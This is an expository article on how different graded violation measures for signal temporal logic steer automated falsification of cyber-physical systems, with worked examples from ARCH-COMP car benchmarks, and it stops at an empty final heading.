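# How the choice of graded violation measure shapes what automated failure search finds

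## How a requirement becomes a number that guides the search

Falsification is a form of automated testing that looks for an input that makes a system break a stated requirement. Engineers developed it for cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars, aircraft and pacemakers in which software controls a physical process. Some of the systems they now test have neural networks in the control loop. Engineers write the requirement as a specification, a statement precise enough for a program to decide whether a run of the system meets it. A run, or trace, records what the system did over time for one input. An input whose run breaks the specification is a counterexample.

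Testers search for counterexamples because they usually can't prove that a system meets its specification. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that verifying systems with both discrete and continuous behaviour is undecidable in general, and that simulation is the only option for many industrial systems. Simulations are slow, so it helps to choose each input carefully. A violation measure guides that choice by giving every run a number for how close it came to breaking the specification, or how badly it broke it. The search then looks for inputs that lower this number. Many different rules can produce the number for the same specification, and a search may find a failure under one rule and miss it under another.

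### The falsification loop

A falsification tool generates an input, runs the system, scores the run and uses the score to pick the next input. For example, ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition among falsification tools, includes a simulated car with an automatic transmission as a benchmark. One of the benchmark's requirements limits the car's speed to 120 during the first 20 seconds.

The cycle begins with an input generator, which turns a short list of numbers into a signal the system can accept. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven numbers between 0 and 100 to set the throttle at evenly spaced points over 50 seconds, and three numbers between 0 and 325 to set the brake. The generator interpolates between the points, so the search covers ten numbers instead of every possible way of driving.

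The simulator takes the throttle and brake signals and returns the vehicle's speed, engine speed and gear over time. Most tools treat the simulator as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the same arrangement for autonomous systems, where the search looks for disturbances that make the system fail. Any AI system that a tester can run and observe could replace the simulator.

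Next the violation measure reduces the run to one number, positive if the run meets the specification and negative if it does not. The optimiser uses that number, along with the earlier inputs and their scores, to propose ten new values. Optimisers do this in different ways. Nelder-Mead keeps a small cluster of points and repeatedly replaces the worst of them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores and samples where the model predicts a low score. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak use a large language model, which receives the recent inputs and scores in its prompt and outputs the next candidate.

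The loop stops at the first negative score or when the budget runs out. In the competition described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each attempt is limited to 1,500 simulations, and tools make ten attempts per requirement because most of them use randomness. Using up the budget without finding a negative score does not show that the system is safe.

In the classical version of the loop, the optimiser receives only the score from each run. The measure reduces fifty seconds of driving to one number, and anything it leaves out cannot influence the next input. Some newer tools give the search more information. The language-model falsifier also includes in its prompt sampled speeds and the time at which the run came closest to failing. CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool in the 2026 competition, computes a reward for each part of a run as the run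 proceeds.

### Signal temporal logic and the min/max rules

Most of these tools take their specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its simplest formulas are atomic conditions, which require some function h of the current signal values to be at least zero. For example, "speed is at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. "Not", "and" and "or" work as in ordinary logic. "Always from a to b" requires a condition to hold at every moment between a and b seconds from now, and "eventually from a to b" requires it to hold at at least one of those moments.

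The standard way of scoring an STL formula goes back to *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), which used a closely related logic. The paper defines the distance between two runs as the largest gap between them at any moment. A passing run's robustness degree is its distance to the nearest failing run, and a failing run's is minus its distance to the nearest passing run. If a passing run has a robustness degree of 0.4, every run that stays within 0.4 of it at all times also passes.

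That distance can seldom be computed, because nobody can write down the whole set of passing runs. Fainekos and Pappas therefore gave rules that build an estimate from the atomic conditions upwards. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restated the rules for STL. A set of rules that computes a formula's number from the numbers of its parts is called a semantics, and this one is known as the min/max semantics. Its output is the standard robustness, written ρ. The score of a whole run is the value of ρ at time 0.

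| Formula | Score at time t | In words |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h(t) | the margin at that moment |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) | the same size with the sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ) | the lower of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) ) | the higher of the two scores |
| always from a to b: φ | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t + a ≤ t′ ≤ t + b | the worst moment in the window |
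| eventually from a to b: φ | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t + a ≤ t′ ≤ t + b | the best moment in the window |

These rules can be nested. Another ARCH-COMP benchmark has five cars driving in a line, and one of its requirements reads: always from 0 to 70 seconds, eventually from 0 to 30 seconds, the gap between the last two cars is at least 15. To score a run, a program finds the widest gap in the 30 seconds following each moment in the first 70 seconds, subtracts 15 from each, and keeps the smallest result. If the widest gap in the worst of those 30-second stretches is 13, the run scores −2.

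When the estimate is inexact, it understates the margin. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0, under the requirement that it always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could drift almost 2 in either direction without breaking the requirement. But its margin within each range is only 1, and the estimate takes the larger of the two margins, so the run scores 1. The estimate is exact for passing runs when the formula uses only "and" and "always".

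A minimum or maximum keeps only one of its input values. This makes min/max scores easy to interpret, but one condition can hide changes in another (masking), and the score has kinks that cause problems for gradient-based optimisers.

### The speed limit as a worked example

In STL the car's requirement reads: always from 0 to 20 seconds, speed ≤ 120. There is one atomic condition, with margin 120 − speed, and "always" takes the smallest margin in the window. The score is therefore

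ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds).

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two throttle profiles, both with the brake off. The first has full throttle at the first three control points and none at the other four. The points are about 8.3 seconds apart, so the throttle begins to close at roughly 16.7 seconds, shortly before the window ends. The highest speed within the window is 119.6, reached at 20 seconds, and the run scores +0.42. The car passes 120 a moment later, when the requirement no longer applies. The second profile keeps the throttle fully open throughout. The speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds and the run scores −0.21, so the tool has found a counterexample.

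The score falls gradually between a gentle drive and these two runs. A run that peaks at 90 scores +30 and one that peaks at 110 scores +10, so an optimiser can compare them and move towards more throttle.

The search needs a number to guide it because failures are rare here. Khandait and colleagues report that uniform random sampling found none in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. They also used Part-X, an algorithm that estimates how much of the input space leads to failure, and the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.07 per cent.

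### What a pass/fail score leaves out

Donzé and Maler object to yes/no verdicts because such verdicts treat a value just over a limit like one far beyond it, and a narrow pass like a comfortable one. The second problem is the one that hinders a search. Under a baseline known as constant semantics, the measure returns +100 for every pass and −100 for every failure. The near miss at 119.6 then scores +100, the same as a car that never moves. As long as every run passes, all the scores are equal, so Nelder-Mead has no worst point to replace, a statistical model has no trend to fit, and the search can find a failure only by chance.

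In *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues tested this on the speed limit, using Nelder-Mead with a budget of 300 simulations. The search found a failure in 8 of 10 attempts with the min/max score and none with the pass/fail score.

Pass/fail scores do better than graded ones where failures are common. On a requirement about first gear in the same car, searches with both measures found a failure every time, but the pass/fail search needed 8.1 simulations on average and the min/max search needed 34.1. Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson compared four solvers and three objective functions in *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, and report that graded scores typically do better than pass/fail ones and that the best combination depends on the model and the specification.

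A search can also find a violation before it has any score to guide it. Both the language-model falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues and GLLMPro, a similar tool in the 2026 competition, broke the speed limit on the first simulation in all ten attempts. A language model given the words "throttle" and "speed" can propose full throttle as its first input. The measure starts to affect the search when the first input doesn't violate the requirement. On a requirement about fourth gear, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, compared with about 48 for random sampling.

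### Sign and order

A measure is sound if a positive score implies that the run satisfies the specification and a negative score implies that the run violates it. Two sound measures cannot give the same run opposite signs, so the same runs count as failures under both.

A run that scores exactly zero may have met the requirement or broken it. As Fainekos and Pappas explain, a point on the boundary of a set is at distance zero from the set, whether or not the boundary belongs to it. For example, the speed limit is "at most 120" in the paper by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues and "below 120" in the competition's list. A run that peaks at exactly 120 meets the first requirement and breaks the second, but scores 0 under both.

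Soundness also doesn't guarantee that a measure can guide the search. One of the measures that Chen and colleagues built uses a minimum wherever min/max semantics would use either a minimum or a maximum. It is sound because it never gives a wrong sign, but it returned zero throughout the search on each of five test problems, and the search found no failures in any of them.

Soundness does not determine how a measure ranks the runs. The optimiser uses the ranking of passing runs to identify promising inputs and choose where to search next. The speed-limit experiment included six measures, all of them sound. Their definitions give the following scores for a run that keeps to the limit.

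| Measure | Score of a passing run | Attempts that found a failure, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Min/max | smallest margin | 8 |
| Additive | smallest margin | 5 |
| Sum-Min | smallest margin | 9 |
| Sum-Product | product of the margins at all moments | 0 |
| TeLEx-style | smallest value of a peaked function of the margin | 0 |
| Pass/fail | a constant | 0 |

The measures in the first three rows gave the optimiser the same scores, because this requirement has a single condition and all three take a minimum over time for a passing run. If the code follows the printed definitions, the spread from 5 to 9, including Sum-Min's lead, is due to chance. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish measures this close together, but they do distinguish all three from the measures that found nothing.

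The TeLEx-style measure failed because it ranks runs differently. It borrows from a tool that learns STL formulas from examples, and its function of the margin rises steeply just above zero, then falls as the margin grows. The car starts from rest with a margin of 120, for which the function gives about 0.008. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and only a margin below roughly 0.008 would give a smaller one. A run that peaks at 119.6 therefore scores the same as a parked car, which makes the measure about as flat as a pass/fail score. Sum-Product has a different problem, because Chen and colleagues saw its products approach and sometimes exceed the computer's numerical limits, at which point the score no longer distinguishes between runs.

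Changing the scores without changing their order has no such effect, at least with Nelder-Mead, which uses only the order. One of Chen and colleagues' variants passes every margin x through the function x·e^(−1/x), with a mirror image for negative margins. This changes the size of every score but not the ranking. On all five test problems, the search needed exactly as many simulations with this variant as with plain min/max: 65, 43, 26, 55 and 352. Bayesian optimisation models the scores themselves, so their size would matter more.

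Sound measures can also send a search in different directions from the same starting point. Ramezani simulated a car with adaptive cruise control behind a lead car, and required the gap between them to stay above a safe distance for 30 seconds. Two numbers set the lead car's acceleration, one for the first 7.5 seconds and one for the rest, and Ramezani mapped the scores with a grid of 400 simulations. Where the lead car accelerates hard and then hardly slows, the gap is smallest at the very start, so all those runs get the same min/max score and an optimiser that starts among them has no direction to follow. A measure based on averages does slope downwards there. In another region, where the lead car accelerates gently at first, the averaging measure slopes the wrong way, while the min/max score still gives useful guidance.

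The order among failing runs matters only when a tester lets the search continue past the first negative score to look for the worst failure. Suppose the transmission car has a speed limit of 120 and its speed is read once per second. In one run, the speed jumps to 130 for a single reading; in another, it stays at 122 for ten readings. Min/max scores these runs −10 and −2, so the jump is the worse failure. Sum-Min adds up the excess over all the readings of a failing run and scores them −10 and −20, so the long, slight overspeed is worse.

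## Writing the conditions and putting them on a common scale

Many requirements combine conditions that use different units. Suppose the transmission car must always keep its vehicle speed below 120 km/h and its engine speed below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm). In one run these peak at 100 km/h and 4,150 rpm, so the margins are 20 km/h and 600 rpm. Min/max semantics takes the lower number, so the run scores 20, the vehicle speed margin. An input that brought the engine 500 rpm closer to its limit at the same peak vehicle speed would still score 20.

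Dividing each margin by its limit gives a speed margin of 20/120, or 0.167, and an engine margin of 600/4,750, or 0.126. The engine condition now sets the score, so the search will favour inputs that raise the engine speed. Recording engine speed in thousands of rpm, without dividing by the limits, has the same effect because the engine margin drops from 600 to 0.6, below the speed margin of 20. Both changes affect which failure the search works towards, but not which runs break the requirement.

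### The scale problem

Masking that comes from units of different size is known as the scale problem. With "and", the condition with the smaller numbers tends to set the score. With "or", it's the condition with the larger numbers. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine speed exceeds 4,000. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the score at each moment is

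max( 4,000 − engine speed, speed − 20 ).

At 2,000 rpm this gives 2,000, whatever the car's speed. If the tester switches to revolutions per hour, the limit becomes 240,000 and the speed matters even less. According to Zhang and colleagues, most requirements in industrial practice are of this kind, in which a trigger calls for a response. They also doubt that any fixed pair of arithmetic operations could replace minimum and maximum without having the same problem. Additive semantics, for instance, lets each condition affect the total but still combines numbers in different units.

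To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues multiplied one output of a simulated system by a power of ten and multiplied the matching limit by the same factor, so the same inputs still broke the requirement. They ran the falsification tool Breach with min/max scores and CMA-ES, an optimiser that samples a group of inputs, keeps the best ones and samples the next group around them. Each requirement had five versions with slightly different limits, and each version got 30 trials. The table gives the average number of trials that found a failure and draws on the fuller tables in Zhang (2020), *Hierarchical Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification*.

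| Requirement and rescaled signal | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below a limit and engine speed below 4,780 (speed) | 29.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | not tested | 0.2 |
| In third gear, speed above a limit (speed) | 30 | 20.2 | 15.4 | not tested | 19.8 |
| In normal mode, fuel-mixture error below a limit (error) | not tested | 14.4 | 16.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The search for a speed or engine failure went from succeeding almost every time to almost never. The car's engine never reaches 4,780 rpm, so only driving too fast can break the requirement. When the speed numbers are a hundredth of their usual size, the speed margin is nearly always the smaller one, so lowering the score means driving faster. When they are ten times their usual size, the engine margin is often the smaller one, and Zhang and colleagues observed Breach searching for inputs that would break the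 engine limit in these trials.

### Equivalent formulas with different scores

The wording of a requirement can also cause masking. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, wanted test engineers to be able to write requirements in Simulink, a block-diagram language that they already use, and have a program translate the diagrams into STL. One common block is the switch, which outputs one of two signals depending on a condition. Their example is a speed limit of 50 in third gear or lower and 200 in higher gears. The translation can take either of two forms:

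- (low gear and speed < 50) or (not low gear and speed < 200)
- (if low gear, then speed < 50) and (if not low gear, then speed < 200)

The two formulas are true for exactly the same runs, but Eddeland and colleagues point out that their robustness can differ. Take a car in second gear at 40 km/h, and score "low gear" as 3 minus the gear number. The margins are 1 for the gear, 10 for the lower speed limit and 160 for the higher one. The min/max rules then give

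- max( min(1, 10), min(−1, 160) ) = 1 for the "or" form
- min( max(−1, 10), max(1, 160) ) = 10 for the "and" form.

At 45 km/h the "or" form still gives 1, while the "and" form has dropped to 5. In third gear the gear margin is zero, and the "or" form gives 0 at every permitted speed. An optimiser using the "and" form can follow the falling score towards the 50 km/h limit. The "or" form gives no such guidance, because the gear margin sets the score instead of the speed.

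### Conditions with only a few possible scores

Some conditions have no useful margin. In Simulink, a requirement diagram outputs 1 while the requirement holds and 0 when it fails. The translator of Eddeland and colleagues can't express every block in STL, so it sometimes treats a block's output as a recorded signal. If it does this with the diagram's final output, "engine speed and speed both stay below their limits" becomes "the output is not 0". The verdict is the same, but the score has only two possible values, as with a pass/fail measure.

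Their scoring rule for equality shows why. The rule gives every comparison the same strength, an arbitrary constant K, and marks it true if the two values are equal and false if they differ, no matter how far apart they are.

The choice of K matters when only part of a requirement has become a true/false signal. Suppose the translator reduces the engine-speed condition to true or false but keeps the car-speed condition as a number. While both conditions hold, the score is the smaller of K and the car's speed margin. If K is 1, the score stays at 1 until the car is within 1 km/h of the limit, whereas if K is 1,000, the score changes with the car's speed throughout. To keep more of a requirement in graded form, Eddeland and colleagues let engineers build diagrams from templates, each with a ready-made STL formula.

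Another way to score an equality is by distance, so that "not in fourth gear" scores 3 in first gear and 1 in third. Zhang shows that this can also leave a search stuck, using the requirement that the car always go faster than 35 km/h in fourth gear. Two different runs from the same search both score 1, because any moment in third gear at less than 36 km/h scores 1 and "always" keeps the lowest score over time. A run that includes such a moment can score below 1 only if at some other moment the car is in fourth gear at less than 36 km/h, by which point it has almost broken the requirement.

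The same reasoning would explain why dividing the speeds by 100 helped with the third-gear requirement in the table. Without the division, a speed margin of 5 km/h in third gear is larger than the 1 that the car scores while passing slowly through second gear, so the margin doesn't affect the overall score. With it, the margin becomes 0.05, which is low enough to set the score.

### Rescaling by known signal ranges

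An obvious remedy is to divide each margin by the largest value it can take, which requires knowing the range of every signal. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) uses a version of this in OGAN, a falsification tool made of two neural networks. One network learns to predict the score of an input, and the other learns to generate inputs that the first predicts will score zero. OGAN needs scores between 0 and 1 because it has to learn from few simulations, and neural networks learn faster from numbers of similar size.

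Their method first computes the ordinary min/max score and identifies the atomic condition that determined it. It then divides the score by the largest margin this condition could have, given the signal ranges. Any run with a score of zero or below gets 0, so OGAN doesn't distinguish a slight failure from a severe one.

Peltomäki and Porres illustrate the method with a requirement that either the speed stays below 50 for 10 seconds or the engine speed exceeds 2,700 at some point in 30 seconds. In their example, the speed never exceeds 5 and the engine speed never exceeds 1,000. The margins are 45 and −1,700, and "or" takes the larger, so the score is 45. The speed condition set that score, and its margin can't exceed 50. Dividing by 50 gives 0.9, a better description of a car that is barely moving than the result of a crude approach, which would divide by 2,100, the largest margin that either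 condition can have. That gives about 0.02, which suggests that the run is close to failing.

This kind of scaling can change the order of runs. Return to the limits of 120 km/h and 4,750 rpm, with both signals starting from zero, and compare two runs:

| Run | Speed margin | Engine margin | Min/max score | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 km/h | 600 rpm | 20 | 20/120 = 0.167 |
| B | 40 km/h | 30 rpm | 30 | 30/4,750 = 0.006 |

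Run A is closer to failing by the min/max score, but by the scaled score the closer run is B, whose engine has used more than 99 per cent of its allowance. Peltomäki and Porres describe closeness by the scaled score as proportional, and accept that it may disagree with the absolute margins.

The scaling doesn't remove the masking, because it takes the minimum before dividing. In run A the speed condition still sets the score, even though the engine is proportionally closer to its limit. If the tester records engine speed in thousands of rpm, the engine condition sets the score instead, and the same run gets 0.126. The score can also jump suddenly. With a speed margin of 20 km/h, it falls from 0.167 to 0.004 when the engine margin drops from 21 to 19 rpm. Dividing each margin before taking the minimum would avoid both problems.

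It's hard to tell how much the scaling helps OGAN, because Peltomäki and Porres didn't compare it with a version that lacks the scaling. Three of the test requirements say that if the engine speed stays below 3,000, the vehicle's speed must stay below some limit for the first few seconds. OGAN found violations of all three in each of ten attempts, but so did three other tools.

Even perfect rescaling assumes that the condition closest to its limit is the one most worth pursuing, and that assumption can fail. Zhang and colleagues test simple rescaling by multiplying vehicle speed values by ten, which brings them to the same order of magnitude as engine speed. This change cut the average number of successes from 11.2 to 0.4. The engine often runs close to 4,780 rpm without reaching it, so comparing the margins fairly directs the search to a limit that it can't break.

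### Choosing one condition at a time

Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the margins by working on one condition at a time. Their method learns from experience which condition to work on. They borrow this approach from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of plays on slot machines with unknown payouts must divide them between trying each machine and returning to the best one so far.

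The method treats each condition as an arm of a multi-armed bandit. In the requirement "always speed below 120 and engine speed below 4,750", breaking either condition breaks the whole requirement, so the method runs a separate search for each. In every round it picks one condition, lets the optimiser propose an input based only on earlier results for that condition, and scores the new run on that condition alone.

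To decide which condition to pick, the method needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on units. Zhang and colleagues call theirs the hill-climbing gain:

gain = (highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far.

Each condition has its own gain, which starts at zero. If the engine margin has fallen from 600 to 570 rpm, its gain is 30/600, or 0.05. If the speed margin has fallen from 20 to 12 km/h, its gain is 8/20, or 0.4, so the speed search looks more promising. Changing units multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the gain stays the same.

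Always picking the condition with the higher gain could mean giving up too early on the other one. The better of the two selection rules they tried, UCB1, therefore adds a bonus for neglected conditions. In round k it picks the condition with the highest value of

average gain + c · √( 2 ln(k − 1) / N ),

where N is the number of times the method has already picked that condition and c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus.

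Requirements with "or" need an extra step, because a run breaks them only if both conditions are false at the same moment. When the method works on one condition, it looks only at the moments when the other is already false. For example, "in fourth gear, speed above 35" means "not in fourth gear, or speed above 35", so the method scores the speed only while the car is in fourth gear. A negative score then guarantees a real failure, and the gear number no longer masks changes in speed. However, a run that never reaches fourth gear can't be scored. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that each condition is easy to make false separately, even if making both false together is hard.

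Changing the units had little effect on this method. Under the same changes as in the first table, the average number of successes stayed between 27.6 and 29.4 out of 30 for the requirement on speed and engine speed, between 28.2 and 29.4 for the third-gear requirement, and between 15 and 17.8 for the fuel mixture. Breach and the bandit method both used CMA-ES, so a difference in optimisers can't explain the result.

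The bandit method also did better in ordinary units. Zhang and colleagues tested 60 requirements in 11 families, and the UCB1 version had a higher average success rate than Breach in every family. For a minimum speed in fourth gear, UCB1 averaged 29.4 successes out of 30 and took 37 seconds on average, while Breach averaged 20.2 and took 210 seconds. Some of the benefit therefore comes from trying both conditions, whatever their units. Trying both is slower when the units already favour the right condition. On the third-gear requirement with speed divided by 100, the bandit method took 80 seconds on average and Breach took 57.

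### Numbers for one part, truth values for the rest

The bandit method handles only two conditions joined by a single "and" or "or" inside an "always". QB-robustness (short for "quantitative" and "Boolean") extends the idea to formulas with more parts. It computes a number for some parts of a formula and uses only the truth value of the others.

For the limits on speed and engine speed, the measure might use the speed margin as a number and check only whether the engine condition is true or false. The program would still recognise a violation of the engine limit, but it would never compare km/h with rpm, so the scale problem wouldn't arise.

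When only one part of a formula is scored numerically, the search needs a way to choose that part. The tool *ForeSee*, which builds on Breach and accompanies the 2021 paper *Effective Hybrid System Falsification Using Monte Carlo Tree Search Guided by QB-Robustness*, arranges the parts of the formula as a tree and explores it with Monte Carlo tree search. This method spends more simulations on branches that have given good results and some on branches it has rarely tried. At the end of a branch, an ordinary optimiser searches for a violation of the chosen part. The tool's developers report that it did better than searches guided by ordinary robustness, and that differences of scale had little effect on it.

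But the method discards some information, because while the search works on speed, it treats an engine at 2,000 rpm the same as one at 4,700. It relies on the tree search to return to the engine later. The tree search can also help where units don't matter. In results from the 2023 competition that Peltomäki and Porres reproduce, ForeSee found a violation of one requirement on the five-car benchmark in nine of ten attempts, and no other listed tool succeeded more than once. That requirement has a single atomic condition inside three nested time operators, so the scale problem can't explain the difference.

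### Ranks and fixed priorities

A search that keeps a group of inputs can compare them by rank. Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), in *Constrained Optimization for Falsification and Conjunctive Synthesis*, used ranks for the reverse task of finding an input that satisfies several conditions at once. This is equivalent to falsifying the negation of the requirement, and the search tries to raise the score above zero. The car in the transmission model had to reach third gear within 30 seconds without its speed exceeding 60 or its engine speed exceeding a limit.

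They give three inputs from such a search as an example:

| Input | Engine margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Min/max score | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| 2 | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| 3 | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

Min/max semantics ranks input 1 above input 2. Input 1 holds the brake down fully and never opens the throttle, but it misses the gear target by only 2 because gear numbers are small. Input 2 reaches third gear, keeps to the speed limit and exceeds the engine limit by 9 rpm, so it is much closer to what the tester wants.

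The rank total, where lower is better, puts input 2 first. It adds up an input's ranks within the group on four measures: the engine margin, how badly it breaks the speed condition, how badly it breaks the gear condition, and how many of those two conditions it breaks. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranks. But ranks ignore the size of the gaps, so inputs that miss the engine limit by 9 rpm and by 180 rpm are only one place apart.

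Sato and colleagues compared the rank method with Breach, using the same implementation of CMA-ES for both and running ten trials per engine limit. With a limit of 2,500 rpm, both methods succeeded in every trial. With a limit of 2,400 rpm, the rank method succeeded nine times and Breach twice. With a limit of 2,300 rpm, the rank method succeeded eight times and Breach never did. The tests covered only one car model and one form of requirement.

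Testers can also set the order of importance themselves. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo, 2020) does this for restrictions on the input, such as a rule that the driver must not press the throttle and brake together. A counterexample that breaks such a rule is unrealistic and of little use. Testers could rewrite the requirement as "if the input obeys the rule, the system behaves correctly", but this brings back an "or" between margins in different units.

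Their alternative converts each margin to a cost between 0 and 1, rounds it to one of a fixed number of levels and gives the input rule more weight. With ten levels, the total is

10 × (level for the input rule) + (level for the requirement),

where each level runs from 0 to 9 and the search tries to lower the total. An input that obeys the rule costs at most 9 and one that breaks it costs at least 10, so the search always prefers obedient inputs. The rounding hides small improvements, and the conversion to costs between 0 and 1 again calls for a suitable scale. In tests on three models and 17 requirements, no approach won everywhere, but those with fixed priorities seemed better on average than the rewritten requirement.

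## Combining several conditions into one score

Masking remains even when the margins share a scale. Suppose a tester expresses both of the transmission car's margins as percentages of their limits. In one run, the vehicle speed peaks 3 per cent below its limit and the engine speed peaks 1 per cent below its limit, so the margins are 3 and 1.

If the car must stay below both limits, the min/max score is the smaller of the two margins, which is 1. The score is still 1 when the vehicle speed moves closer to its limit and its margin falls to 2, because the other margin is still 1. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem.

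If the car only has to stay below one of the two limits, a run breaks the requirement by exceeding both. The score is then the larger margin, 3, and it stays at 3 when the engine comes closer to its limit. With "or", the score depends only on the condition furthest from failing, although the search has to break both. The score can also improve while one condition moves further from failing. If the margins change from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 2.4, the score improves from 3 to 2.5, although the engine margin has more than doubled.

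### Additive semantics

Additive semantics replaces the minimum and maximum with two kinds of sum, so that more than one condition can affect the score. It comes from Valued Booleans, a logic that stores a truth value and a separate non-negative number for each formula. A run that lands exactly on a limit therefore still counts as a pass or a failure, which a signed score of zero can't show. Eddeland and colleagues applied the additive rules to falsification. In signed scores they look like this, where x and y are the sizes of the two margins:

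| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds by x | holds by y | 1 / (1/x + 1/y) | x + y |
| holds by x | fails by y | −y | x |
| fails by x | holds by y | −x | y |
| fails by x | fails by y | −(x + y) | −1 / (1/x + 1/y) |

The "or" column follows from the "and" column, because "p or q" means the same as "not (not p and not q)". If p holds by x and q holds by y, then "not p" fails by x and "not q" fails by y. Combining these failures with "and" gives −(x + y), and the outer "not" reverses the sign to x + y.

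The scores are the same as under min/max when one condition holds and the other fails, but differ in the first and last rows. When both conditions of an "and" hold, the rule takes a harmonic sum of their scores, the formula for the resistance of two resistors in parallel. Eddeland and colleagues explain that one failure would break the requirement, but the tester doesn't know which condition can fail, so both should count. When both conditions fail, the rule adds the two violations, because repairing the requirement would mean repairing both.

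For the car that must stay below both limits, margins of 3 and 1 give an additive score of 1/(1/3 + 1/1), or 0.75. If the vehicle speed moves closer to its limit and its margin drops from 3 to 2, the additive score falls to 0.67, whereas the minimum stays at 1. For the car that only has to stay below one limit, the same change lowers the additive score from 4 to 3.

Additive semantics scores "if p then q" like "not p or q", except that it multiplies the score of p by a constant k chosen by the tester. For example, a requirement might say that the car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine speed exceeds 4,000. While the engine speed is below 4,000 and the car is faster than 20, the score is k times the engine speed's distance from 4,000 plus the car's margin above 20. A large k gives more weight to progress towards p, which encourages the optimiser to make p true first and then look for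 a way to make q false.

### When the additive score hides progress

A score that depends on every condition can rise even when the input moves closer to a failure. Suppose that, for the car that must obey both limits, the speed margin grows from 3 to 10 while the engine margin shrinks from 1 to 0.9. The minimum falls from 1 to 0.9 because the engine is closer to its limit, but the additive score rises from 0.75 to 0.83 because the car has slowed down so much. An optimiser that tries to lower the additive score would therefore reject the new input.

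The harmonic sum limits this effect by giving more weight to low margins. For small changes, it weights conditions in inverse proportion to the squares of their margins. With a speed margin of 3 and an engine margin of 1, a small change in the engine margin therefore counts nine times as much as an equal change in the speed margin. If the engine margin falls to 0.9, the speed margin has to rise to 4.5 to cancel the improvement. If the engine margin falls to 0.75 or less, no rise in the speed margin can cancel it, because the harmonic sum is always below the smaller margin.

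With two satisfied conditions, the additive score lies between half the lower margin and the full lower margin, so any input that at least halves the lower margin also lowers the score. With 100 conditions, the score can be as little as a hundredth of the lowest margin, so even a much larger reduction in one margin can fail to lower the score if the other margins rise. For an "or", the score is a plain sum, which gives every satisfied condition the same weight.

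In the tests by Eddeland and colleagues, each semantics clearly did better on some requirements. Additive scores helped with a requirement that lists the gears a car should be in during five time windows. Eddeland and colleagues explain that each part is easy to break alone but that breaking all of them at once is difficult. This explanation fits parts joined by "or", but the printed formula joins them with "and", so breaking any one part would violate the requirement.

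The additive score would have a large advantage over min/max for an "or" of gear conditions. Each condition is an equality, so it has the constant strength K whether it holds or fails. If five of them hold, min/max gives K until the last one fails. The additive score starts at 5K and drops by K with each failure, so it reflects how many conditions the search still has to break.

Additive scores did not improve results for an analogue-to-digital converter whose requirement has three parts joined by "and". One part was by far the easiest to break. Eddeland and colleagues suggest that information about the two harder parts diluted the useful information about the easy one.

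### Which properties each semantics has

These examples depend on two properties. A semantics is monotone if lowering one atomic condition's score, with the others unchanged, never raises the total. It is sensitive if changing one atomic condition's score always changes the total. Eddeland and colleagues call a formula without monotonicity "disastrous for falsification", because the optimiser would rank a better test case as worse. If the search stops at the first failure, sensitivity matters only for passing runs.

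They would also like the scores to obey the ordinary laws of logic, so that a tester doesn't have to think about how to write the requirement. Commutativity means that "p and q" scores the same as "q and p". Associativity means that brackets make no difference in "p and q and r". Idempotence means that "p and p" scores the same as p.

Min/max and additive semantics are both sound, monotone, commutative and associative. Min/max semantics is also idempotent, but it isn't sensitive. Additive semantics isn't idempotent, since "p and p" scores 0.5 when p alone scores 1. It is sensitive for an "and" whose conditions all hold, but not for an "or" in which only one holds.

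Without idempotence, repeating a condition gives it more weight. A program may introduce the repetition without the tester noticing. In the diagram with the gear-dependent speed limit, Eddeland and colleagues also require the engine speed to stay below 5,000 rpm. The translation has one row for low gears and one for high gears, and the engine limit appears in both.

For the same reason, rearranging a formula can change its additive score. "p and (q or r)" is logically the same as "(p and q) or (p and r)", but the second form contains p twice. If all three conditions hold by a margin of 1, the first form scores 0.67 and the second scores 1.

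### Why no measure has all of them

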